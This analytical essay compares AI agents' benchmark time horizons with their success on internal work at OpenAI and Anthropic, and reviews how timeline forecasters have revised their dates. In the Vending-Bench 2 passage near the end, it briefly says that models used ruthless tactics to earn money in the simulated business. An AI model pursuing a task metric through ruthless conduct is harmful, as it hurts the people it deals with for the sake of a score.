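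According to an earlier edition of the report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI agent classified the outcome of each task, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose 100 tasks had a clear outcome and 46 of them succeeded. If another 50 were uncertain, the true success rate across all 150 could be anything from 31% to 64%.

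The requirement that nobody steps in is also strict. In the September data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so some of the tasks that don't count as successes in November may have needed only one hint from a researcher. The model gets no hints on a METR task either, but it also doesn't have to work out what the person wanted.

OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents useful even at these success rates. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. The Rundown AI also describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. In September, OpenAI reported that fewer researchers were coming to the office hours where teams helped with technical problems, and that one team had stopped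 holding them. But interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless output that someone has to clean up.

### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

Ramez Naam uses the internal data to argue that the evaluation gap is enormous. He compares 80% time horizons, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His ratios imply that the horizon for agents inside each company is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whose data come from the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. He estimates that on METR's tasks, the horizon would be 33 times as long for OpenAI's models and 41 times as long for Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's.

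Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, so the gap is widening. He thinks forecasters had to rely on benchmarks when there were no data from real work, but should now change their forecasts.

OpenAI's published success rates support his figure for work tasks. If the typical task length is 2.8 hours in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one, fitting METR's formula to the two October rates gives a slope (β) of 0.46, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is close to his 12 minutes, but it is extrapolated from much longer tasks.

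The benchmark side is less direct because Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into time horizons instead of using horizons that METR measured. The conversion relies on the past relationship between the two scales. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. At the original rate of about 5 ECI points per doubling of the horizon, a model 15 points above GPT-5 would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours 20 minutes. At 4 points per doubling, the same model would have a horizon of about 5 hours 36 minutes.

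The converted horizons can be checked against the 40 hours, or one working week, in METR's November update, which is presumably METR's usual 50% horizon. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth as long, or 8 hours, which is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam's ratio of 33 is therefore about right, if the two kinds of horizon are comparable at all.

His larger ratios are harder to defend. He estimates that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The increase from 33 to 133 doesn't show growth over time, because the smaller ratio compares each company's internal results with its own model, while the larger one uses the best model from any company. With the same slope of 0.6, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would mean a 50% horizon of about 130 hours, or more than three working weeks,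 whereas METR's measurements in November pointed to about one working week.

### Which replies hold up

One of the three replies Naam lists to his argument is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. The conversion is rough, but METR's own results give nearly the same ratio, so a better measure would hardly close the gap. Better statistics would not close it either. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that allowing for errors in task lengths might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. Both corrections are uncertain, but they are far smaller than a factor of 33, and the second would slightly widen the gap at 80%.

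Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google miss the most advanced use of AI. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading here means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. METR's October assessment also found signs of a speed-up at Anthropic, though outsiders can't see most of the key evidence.

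The LessWrong user Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, uses OpenAI's data to argue against the claim that AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic. OpenAI's models aren't very far behind Anthropic's, so OpenAI should be seeing a large effect too if the claim were true. OpenAI researchers' use of AI and output of code have risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled out.

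An Anthropic lead could explain part of the ratio of 133, but it can't explain the ratio of 33, because both sides of that comparison concern OpenAI's models. It also matters for forecasts of when the first company will automate its research, since that depends on whichever company is ahead.

The reply about impossible tasks is much stronger. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, such as finding a bug that doesn't exist. METR removes broken tasks from its collection, but an employer can't remove impossible requests from the work. Suppose 15% of requests at every length are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones. With a slope of 0.6, this cuts its 80% horizon to a fifth of what it would be if every request were possible. If 20% or more are impossible, no agent will ever have an 80% horizon. The 50% horizon falls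 by only about a third when 15% are impossible.

Another reply, which Naam doesn't list, is that METR and OpenAI may be counting different people's hours. METR times people who are new to the code, while OpenAI's estimates may describe its own researchers, who know their systems. If so, a task that takes them one hour might take an outsider three. The gap would then be 11 instead of 33, or about 2 if 15% of the requests were impossible as well. Nobody has measured the time difference or the share of impossible requests at OpenAI, so these corrections show only that the size of the gap is very uncertain.

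Researchers also delegate harder tasks as agents improve. OpenAI found in September that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose agents' success rate rises from 60% to 80% on routine tasks and from 20% to 40% on hard ones, while the share of hard tasks rises from 20% to 60%. Their overall success rate then rises from 52% to 56%, even though they improved by 20 percentage points on both kinds of task.

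But researchers may also have learned which tasks suit agents and chosen those, which would make progress look faster than it was. The Rundown AI suggests this as a possible reason for the rise from 23% to 46%. We know the mix of tasks changed, but not whether the change raised or lowered the measured trend.

METR's warnings about other fields give reason to expect a large gap in level. The gap between software and visual computer use was about as large as Naam's, and METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

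### A constant gap and a widening one

As with the differences between fields, a constant gap only delays a forecast, while a widening one can make the benchmark trend nearly useless for predicting dates. Suppose models have a horizon of 40 hours on tests, and it doubles every four months. Their horizon at work is 32 times shorter, at 1 hour 15 minutes. The table shows how long the horizon at work would take to reach three milestones if it also doubled every four months, and if it doubled every eight months.

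| Milestone (human working time) | On tests | At work, doubling every 4 months | At work, doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | Now | 20 months | 40 months |
| One month (160 hours) | 8 months | 28 months | 56 months |
| Eight months (1,280 hours) | 20 months | 40 months | 80 months |

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles as fast at work as on tests, results at work stay 20 months behind, so a forecaster can read a date off METR's chart and add 20 months. With the slower doubling time at work, the delay keeps growing with task length and is 40 months for week-long tasks and 60 months for the longest tasks. The forecaster would then need to know the trend in results at work, and the trend on tests would add little.

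OpenAI's figures give some idea of which case is closer to the truth. The next table uses the fit above for both months. For the tests, it uses METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, as given by Planned Obsolescence, and the working week from November. The 80% horizons on tests assume a slope of 0.6.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon at OpenAI | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
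| 50% horizon on tests | 12 hours | 40 hours |
| Ratio at 50% | 14 | 18 |
| 80% horizon at OpenAI | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 80% horizon on tests | 2.4 hours | 8 hours |
| Ratio at 80% | 11 | 30 |

At 50% success, OpenAI's internal horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the horizon on METR's tests. The ratio between the two hardly changed, and the small increase is not meaningful given the wide margin of error for Opus 4.6. At 80% success, the internal horizon barely grew and the gap nearly tripled. Naam is therefore probably right that the gap is widening at 80%, the reliability level he chose, but a forecaster could use the 50% results from the same data to argue for a nearly constant delay.

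Impossible requests could also account for some of the widening. If 15% of requests were impossible in both months, the same fit puts agents' 80% horizon on the possible tasks at 17 minutes in March and 34 minutes in October. At that rate, the horizon doubles about every seven months, while the uncorrected figures imply that it doubles every 19 months. These estimates rest on two success rates per month and a changing mix of tasks, so they aren't conclusive. OpenAI could narrow the range of estimates considerably by having people attempt a random sample of the tasks its agents failed.

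The success rate an agent needs depends on the work. A researcher who can quickly see that an experiment has failed may be happy with an agent that succeeds half the time, particularly since more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers run at least four agents at once at their daily peak. A company that wants to remove the researcher needs a success rate closer to 80% or 99%, and the evidence for a widening gap is strongest at those rates.

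One of Greenblatt's forecasts can be checked against the internal data without any conversion from benchmarks. Writing for Redwood Research, he expected that by early 2027 agents would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled research engineer inside an AI company a full working day. In October, OpenAI's agents had a fitted 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes. At one doubling every five months, they would reach eight hours in the summer of 2027. His forecast assumes an engineer who lacks much of the background to the task, so his day-long tasks may be somewhat easier than those in OpenAI's data.

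## How forecasters allow for what benchmarks leave out

Around the start of 2025, Eli Lifland described a way to forecast dates from benchmarks while accepting that they overstate what AI can do at work. In this method, which he called the "benchmarks and gaps" argument, he predicts when AI will saturate one hard and relevant benchmark, lists the gaps between that benchmark and the real work, and adds time for each gap.

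### Adding time for each gap

Lifland chose RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, such as making a training program run faster. His endpoint was AI that makes algorithms improve five times as fast as they would with only AI from 2024 or earlier. He thought this AI would have to automate almost all research engineering, the work of setting up and monitoring experiments. It would also need "research taste", or judgement about which experiments to run, at least as good as the median AI company researcher's.

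Lifland gave roughly even odds that AI would saturate RE-Bench by the end of 2025. After that, AI would still have to handle much longer projects, slower or vaguer feedback and larger codebases, and become much cheaper or faster than people. He found it quite plausible that AI would close all the gaps, including those he hadn't thought of, by the end of 2028.

Those dates leave three years for the gaps. Lifland first estimates how long each gap would take at the 2024 pace of progress, then adjusts for growth in computing power and for help from partly automated research. For example, if the four known gaps would take 12, 12, 8 and 4 months at the 2024 pace and the unknown ones another 12, the total is 48 months. If progress averages a third faster than in 2024, the gaps take 36 months and the forecast date is the end of 2028. If every gap takes twice as long, the date moves to the end of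 2031. The result therefore depends mostly on how long the gaps take, and Lifland acknowledged that there was little data on how fast AI crosses them.

Companies can train models for a skill once someone measures it well, as with the ARC-AGI puzzles. The skills that benchmarks leave out are the ones nobody measures well, so models will probably improve at them more slowly than benchmark scores rise.

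Another possible gap is the ability to invent new concepts, which RE-Bench doesn't test. If AGI requires an idea as new as the language model once was, automated engineers might not find it any sooner. Lifland answers that making experiments easier to run should produce new ideas faster too. The history of one algorithm fits both views. Judea Pearl devised belief propagation, a method of calculating with probabilities, in 1982. It would have run on a 1960s computer, so neither computing power nor programming delayed it. But Robert Gallager had published essentially the same method in 1962 for correcting errors in messages, and researchers only recognised the connection in 1996. An AI that had read everything might have spotted the connection decades earlier, but someone still had to invent the method first.

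### Choosing a required time horizon

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, at first used a single number instead of a list of gaps. Each forecaster chose the time horizon at which AI would count as an Automated Coder, and the model estimated when AI would reach it. Kokotajlo required an 80% horizon of three years. A requirement that long makes some sense because real projects are messier than METR's tasks.

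In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that he had cut the requirement to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. A simple extrapolation shows how much each change matters. It starts from an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, roughly that of Opus 4.6, and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Required horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Time needed |
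|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 11.3 | 62 months |
| 3 years | 4 months | 11.3 | 45 months |
| 1 year | 4 months | 9.7 | 39 months |

The faster doubling brings the date forward by 17 months, and the lower requirement by only 6. Kokotajlo's own median, mid-2028, was earlier than any of these dates, partly because the full model includes the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

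Forecasters set the required horizon by judgement and can't check it until an Automated Coder exists. If the horizon doubles every four months, a requirement ten times too low makes the forecast about 13 months too early. Kokotajlo also risks counting Opus 4.6 twice in his revision. He shortened the doubling time partly because of the model's long horizon, and he lowered the requirement because of its quality. Making both changes is justified only if Opus 4.6 was more useful than its horizon suggested.

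### Extrapolating uplift

In August, the authors added two methods that don't need a required horizon, one based on uplift and the other on revenue. They prefer uplift, here meaning how much faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The time until an Automated Coder is then

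*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

where *u* is uplift today, *U* is the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide, and *d* is the doubling time of uplift minus 1.

In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1. With these estimates, uplift would reach 3 after 5 months, 5 after 10, 9 after 15 and 17 after 20. It would reach 20 after 5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months, in May 2028. The next table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

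| Estimates | Months until an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | 25 |
| Uplift of 4 today | 13 |
| Uplift of 1.04 today | 44 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 34 |

Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds only about four months. The authors are therefore right that the endpoint is a smaller problem here than with time horizons. But the method needs good estimates of today's uplift and how fast it is growing, and the available estimates are poor.

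Kokotajlo regards the uplift of 1.04 as something like a lower bound. It comes from METR's second trial with programmers, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's results probably understate the benefit. The uplift of 4 is the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. Kokotajlo also considered Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research work as a whole.

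The growth rate depends even more on what employees report. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

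He argues that employees' optimism affects the doubling time only if it has grown. If they always report three times the true gain, the error cancels out. But his own estimate of 2 implies that they had come to exaggerate the gain threefold. If the first survey was accurate, the true gain grew only fourfold, and with the same correction for Mythos Preview, the doubling time is about 6 months. An Automated Coder would then arrive in late 2028.

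There are good reasons to distrust both staff surveys and output figures. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the risk from automated research, because the sample was small, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

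### Whether three methods make a stronger forecast

In the revenue method, forecasters guess how much the leading AI company will earn when it first builds an Automated Coder. They relate revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. If an Automated Coder required ten times today's revenue, it would be 15 points away, or about a year at the pace the forecasters assumed in August.

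Revenue is useful evidence because customers pay for results at work, but it also depends on prices, competition and the supply of chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd attributed the apparent acceleration in AI revenue to Anthropic. He thought Anthropic's growth might slow to the overall rate of the field now that it had caught up with OpenAI. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also expected a slowdown and assumed revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year instead of Anthropic's usual tenfold.

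With Kokotajlo's estimates, all three methods gave nearly the same date. He was struck that they agreed independently, and took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. However, the methods are only partly independent. All three use the same model of how computing power and automated research drive progress, and one person supplied the estimates for all of them. The revenue method also uses the ECI, and the correction for Mythos Preview uses Anthropic's version of it. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing their estimates but may have been unconsciously biased. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own values.

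If each of the three methods had a typical error of 12 months and the errors were unrelated, their average would have a typical error of about 7 months. If the errors had a correlation of 0.7, the average would have a typical error of nearly 11 months, hardly better than one method alone. The authors' overall forecasts also differ from one another far more than the results of Kokotajlo's three methods do.

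| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These August forecasts for the Automated Coder assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible. Lifland and Halstead added time for mistakes in the model and for obstacles it omits, such as a shortage of training data. Halstead, for example, lowered the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%. They made these adjustments without a formula, but that may be the most honest way to allow for gaps that nobody has identified.

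### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

In November, the authors changed their forecasts much more, mainly because of METR's assessment of research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR had scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try them.

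The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included other companies' models. It said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

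METR guessed AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. The full evidence might not settle the matter either. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain.

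Some of Anthropic's own estimates are close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These figures come from the same company's data, so they provide only limited confirmation.

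Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. The published part of this estimate of research speed is largely a benchmark trend, so it doesn't fully avoid the limits of benchmarks.

### The November forecast

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined its two main figures into one estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. If progress is twice as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 is 1.74). Even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

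The authors' new forecasts are for the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the best human researchers but no AI. Kokotajlo previously gave even odds of reaching it before 2029. All the authors now expect it in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

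They reached these dates with several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much uplift each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
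| Extrapolation of the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates are again close together, and the methods share inputs. Most rely on Anthropic's data about itself, and two use uplift reported by staff. The earliest date also comes from a small, unusual part of the model's output. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulations with Kokotajlo's estimates would have reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November. If the model leaves out the real cause of the acceleration, those simulations match METR's figure for the wrong reason and may be a poor guide to what happens next.

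The estimated speed-up had a prior chance of only 4%, so METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't, just to make it as likely as not. The evidence may be that strong, since METR saw far more than it could publish, or the 4% may have been much too low. The authors lean towards the second explanation and discuss several reasons their model might have been wrong, but they reached no firm conclusion. They also say they published quickly because the topic is urgent, and that the modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

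Cotra's analysis of the same report shows how far the new estimate is from the old ones. AI progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If each contributed half and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Better methods depend on researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, methods improve with the square root of the work done, so tripling their pace takes nine times as much work. Cotra arrives at an uplift of about 10, partly because new ideas become harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

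Kokotajlo's estimates from August imply an uplift of only about 2.5 by early November. They cover coding alone, where AI probably helps more than in research as a whole, so the difference would probably be even larger if they covered all research. Either the August estimates were far too low for Anthropic, or METR's figure or Cotra's assumptions exaggerate the effect. The match with the employees' reports somewhat supports Cotra, but METR had already found such reports hard to trust.

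The lower estimates in METR's report would remove most of the surprise. If progress is 1.4 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, the speed-up due to AI is 1.3, which is the top of the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz. The case for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 therefore depends heavily on trusting evidence that outsiders can't see and on treating Anthropic's data separately, which is reasonable if Anthropic is ahead.

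### Other reasons why the index might have sped up

Anthropic's scores might also have risen quickly because of one unusually good model. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could support a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace also fits quite well. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, it would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 1.7. The distinction matters for forecasts because a one-time jump doesn't keep adding extra points every year as a faster pace does.

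Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score had also accelerated earlier, by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. AI was doing very little AI research then, so a new training method can evidently almost double the pace without much automation of research. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with a period almost entirely after that change, so the earlier acceleration can't explain the recent one, but another advance in training could.

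Computing power for experiments is another possible explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that training compute didn't grow faster but argues that experiments probably got more computing power. If so, researchers could have tested more ideas without being much more productive themselves. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article but became more doubtful on reflection.

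### From AI research to all other work

Tadepalli also objects that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but expect progress in other fields to be delayed by the need for data that AI companies can't easily collect. An acceleration at Anthropic gives them no reason to change their minds about other fields, yet the chance of AI better than all top experts before 2028 depends on progress in those fields.

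A variant of the November model shows how much such a gap could matter. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) divides research taste into two skills: choosing small experiments whose results will hold up at full scale, and choosing measures that reflect real value. Researchers can check the first fairly quickly, but the second is much harder to check. In the November model, AI's research taste improves by 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace. If both skills improve that fast, AI surpasses top experts at virtually everything in June 2027. If the second skill improves by only 0.5 standard deviations, the date moves to February 2029.

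The 20-month delay follows from a slower rate that ronbodkin assumed rather than measured. Even so, the delay shows that the November forecast depends on how quickly AI learns a kind of judgement that AECI hardly tests.

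## What results would change the forecasters' reading

### What has already moved the forecasts

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to automate all AI research by the start of 2029. In August, after the release of GPT-5, he cut this to 15% because the year's progress had included no very large jumps. His estimate for the start of 2033 fell less, from 50% to 45%.

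He thought that full automation by 2029 would probably require AI that succeeded at 80% of month-long tasks by about the start of 2028. Time horizons would have to double every 96 days. He expected them to double every 170 days, so he gave this step a 25% chance. He then allowed about two more years before AI could automate research engineering, and another three to eighteen months for the rest of AI research. But a year of steady progress also made him trust the long-run trend more, so the 2033 figure hardly moved.

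By April 2026 he had raised the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 to just under 30%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had exceeded his expectations, and Redwood Research puts the doubling time for 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, close to the pace he had considered unlikely. He also said he had underestimated models on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He had expected their horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and he now thought the factor was about 20.

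Cotra revised her forecast for 2026 even faster. In January, she guessed that the year's longest time horizon would be 24 hours and gave about a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. In March, Planned Obsolescence called her January forecasts for software much too conservative, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours. METR found a time horizon of roughly 40 hours in November, so her January forecast was low but not badly wrong, and her March correction may have gone too far.

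### How the predictions in AI 2027 turned out

*AI 2027* made many dated predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change expected to take a year would take about 18 months. They raised the figure to 75% in July and gave a range of 70–90% in August.

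| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | By October 2025 |

AI's uplift to research was also lower than the scenario predicted, mainly because its authors had since lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. This miss matters more than the one on SWE-bench because uplift is the closest of these measures to ability at work.

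The overall grade depends a good deal on how it is calculated. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The pace for time horizons is 104% against a typical run of the authors' 2025 model but only 66% against the curve they originally published, which contained an error. The August grading also left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, when SWE-bench scores had risen by only a fifth of the predicted amount, so some of the improvement since February may come from the change in the list of predictions.

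In November, by contrast, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

### Whether only the dates change

Forecasters who keep postponing their predicted dates never have to admit that the underlying argument was wrong. *How I hope the EA community will respond*, an essay addressed to effective altruists about the AI boom collapsing, recommends treating such "repeated can kicks" as a reason to rethink everything from the beginning.

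The dates have moved both ways, however. Greenblatt's probability fell from 25% to 15% and then doubled. In its April update, the AI Futures Project reminded readers that it had promised to revise in both directions, although all three of its updates in 2026 brought the dates forward. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests bias, because forecasters who can predict which way their next revision will go should make it now. But three is a short run, and all three would go the same way a quarter of the time if each was equally likely to go either way.

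Some revisions also changed more than a date. Greenblatt now distinguishes sharply between tasks that a model can check for itself and tasks that need judgement, and he says judgement is improving much more slowly. Kokotajlo and Lifland stopped relying mainly on time horizons. All three still expect more computing power and research to produce AGI fairly soon. But we can't learn much from that agreement, because anyone who stopped expecting this would no longer be a short-timeline forecaster.

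### What makes a result informative

A result is evidence for one explanation over another only if it is more likely when the first is true than when the second is. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that scores are rising because models are gaining a general ability and that they are rising because companies are giving models practice at particular kinds of task. The table shows, with invented numbers, how four results would change that person's odds.

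| Result | Chance if the ability is general | Chance if it is practice | Probability of general ability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| New record on a coding benchmark | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| No new record | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| Strong result in an unusual field nobody trained for | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Weak result in that field | 40% | 90% | 31% |

The last column is the chance under general ability divided by the sum of the two chances. For the coding record, that is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or 51%. New coding records are likely under both explanations, so another one would barely change the probability. Even ten in a row, if each counted as separate evidence, would raise it to only 63%. One strong result in the unusual field would raise it to 86%.

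That calculation assumes the developer did not train the model for the field. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it secretly did, and that a model trained this way succeeds 90% of the time under either explanation. The chance of a strong result is then 69% if the ability is general and 34% if it comes from practice. After a strong result, the probability that the ability is general is only 67%.

Forecasters sometimes reason this way explicitly. Wiblin was impressed that time horizons were doubling every four months, but he had expected it, so his forecast didn't change. A reader of Greenblatt's August 2025 post asked whether Greenblatt was making too much of a single release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. If so, a modest result was likely whether or not progress was slowing.

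### Results that would separate the two explanations

| Result to look for | If the ability is general | If it is practice | Data so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on a sealed test in an unfamiliar field | Rise with each generation of models | Hardly rise | Mostly games |
| Time horizons on judgement tasks | Grow about as fast as on verifiable tasks | Grow more slowly | A handful of tasks |
| Ratio of test horizons to workplace horizons | Stays about the same | Grows | A few months from OpenAI |
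| Uplift while scores rise | Rises too | Levels off | Staff surveys and flawed trials |
| Progress after spending on training environments slows | Continues in most fields | Stops where the money stops | None published |

These results bear on what benchmark scores mean, and only indirectly on when AGI will arrive, because a company with enough money could still produce AGI by training models for one field after another.

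### A sealed test in an unfamiliar field

Burnham proposes testing models on something unusual. This could be, for example, diagnosing faults in old church organs, with the tasks kept off the internet and given once to each of several generations of models. In his deep world, the newest models should beat their predecessors at organ repair by about as much as they do elsewhere. We would learn much less from a single model's score, because organ repair might just be easy or hard.

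ARC-AGI-3 and EBR-bench come close, but both use games. Another partial substitute is Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. Wiblin reports that models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later, while the test's makers think a good human player could earn over $60,000. Developers have little commercial reason to make models good at this game, so the tenfold gain is some evidence of general ability. The test is public, though, and its scores can mislead. Some newer models did worse because their training made them less willing to use ruthless tactics.

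### Judgement tasks and verifiable tasks

In July, Wiblin called it unfortunate that no evaluation could show whether AI was improving faster at clean tasks or messy ones. The two kinds of task are so different that it isn't clear what "20% better" at one and "10% better" at the other would mean.

Time horizons would provide a common unit, but METR would need far more judgement tasks than the five it used for Claude Opus 5.5. With about 30 tasks, chance makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of about 2.3, so the growth between two separate measurements is uncertain by a factor of about 3.2. Over one year, a horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold, and one that doubles every eight months grows 2.8-fold. These differ by a factor of only 2.8, so 30 tasks would not quite distinguish them after one year but would after two. Human time may also be a poor measure of the difficulty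 of judgement tasks, because an expert can make a good decision in a minute that a beginner wouldn't make in a month.

Anthropic has data that could show a trend sooner. It looked at past decisions about research direction and asked whether Claude Mythos Preview would have suggested something better. According to Wiblin, the model did so in 64% of the cases where researchers thought they had chosen badly, but in only 20% where they thought they had chosen well. AI judged which direction was better, so the figures may be too high. If Anthropic gave each new model the same decisions and had people grade the answers, it could measure progress in judgement directly.

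### Benchmark horizons and workplace horizons

In April, Greenblatt thought that horizons on random tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that the gap wasn't growing quickly. OpenAI's figures imply a much larger gap, partly because they count only tasks that agents finish without help. Between March and October, the gap hardly grew at 50% success, which fits Greenblatt's view that it wasn't growing quickly, but it nearly tripled at 80% success, the level Naam used for his ratio of 33.

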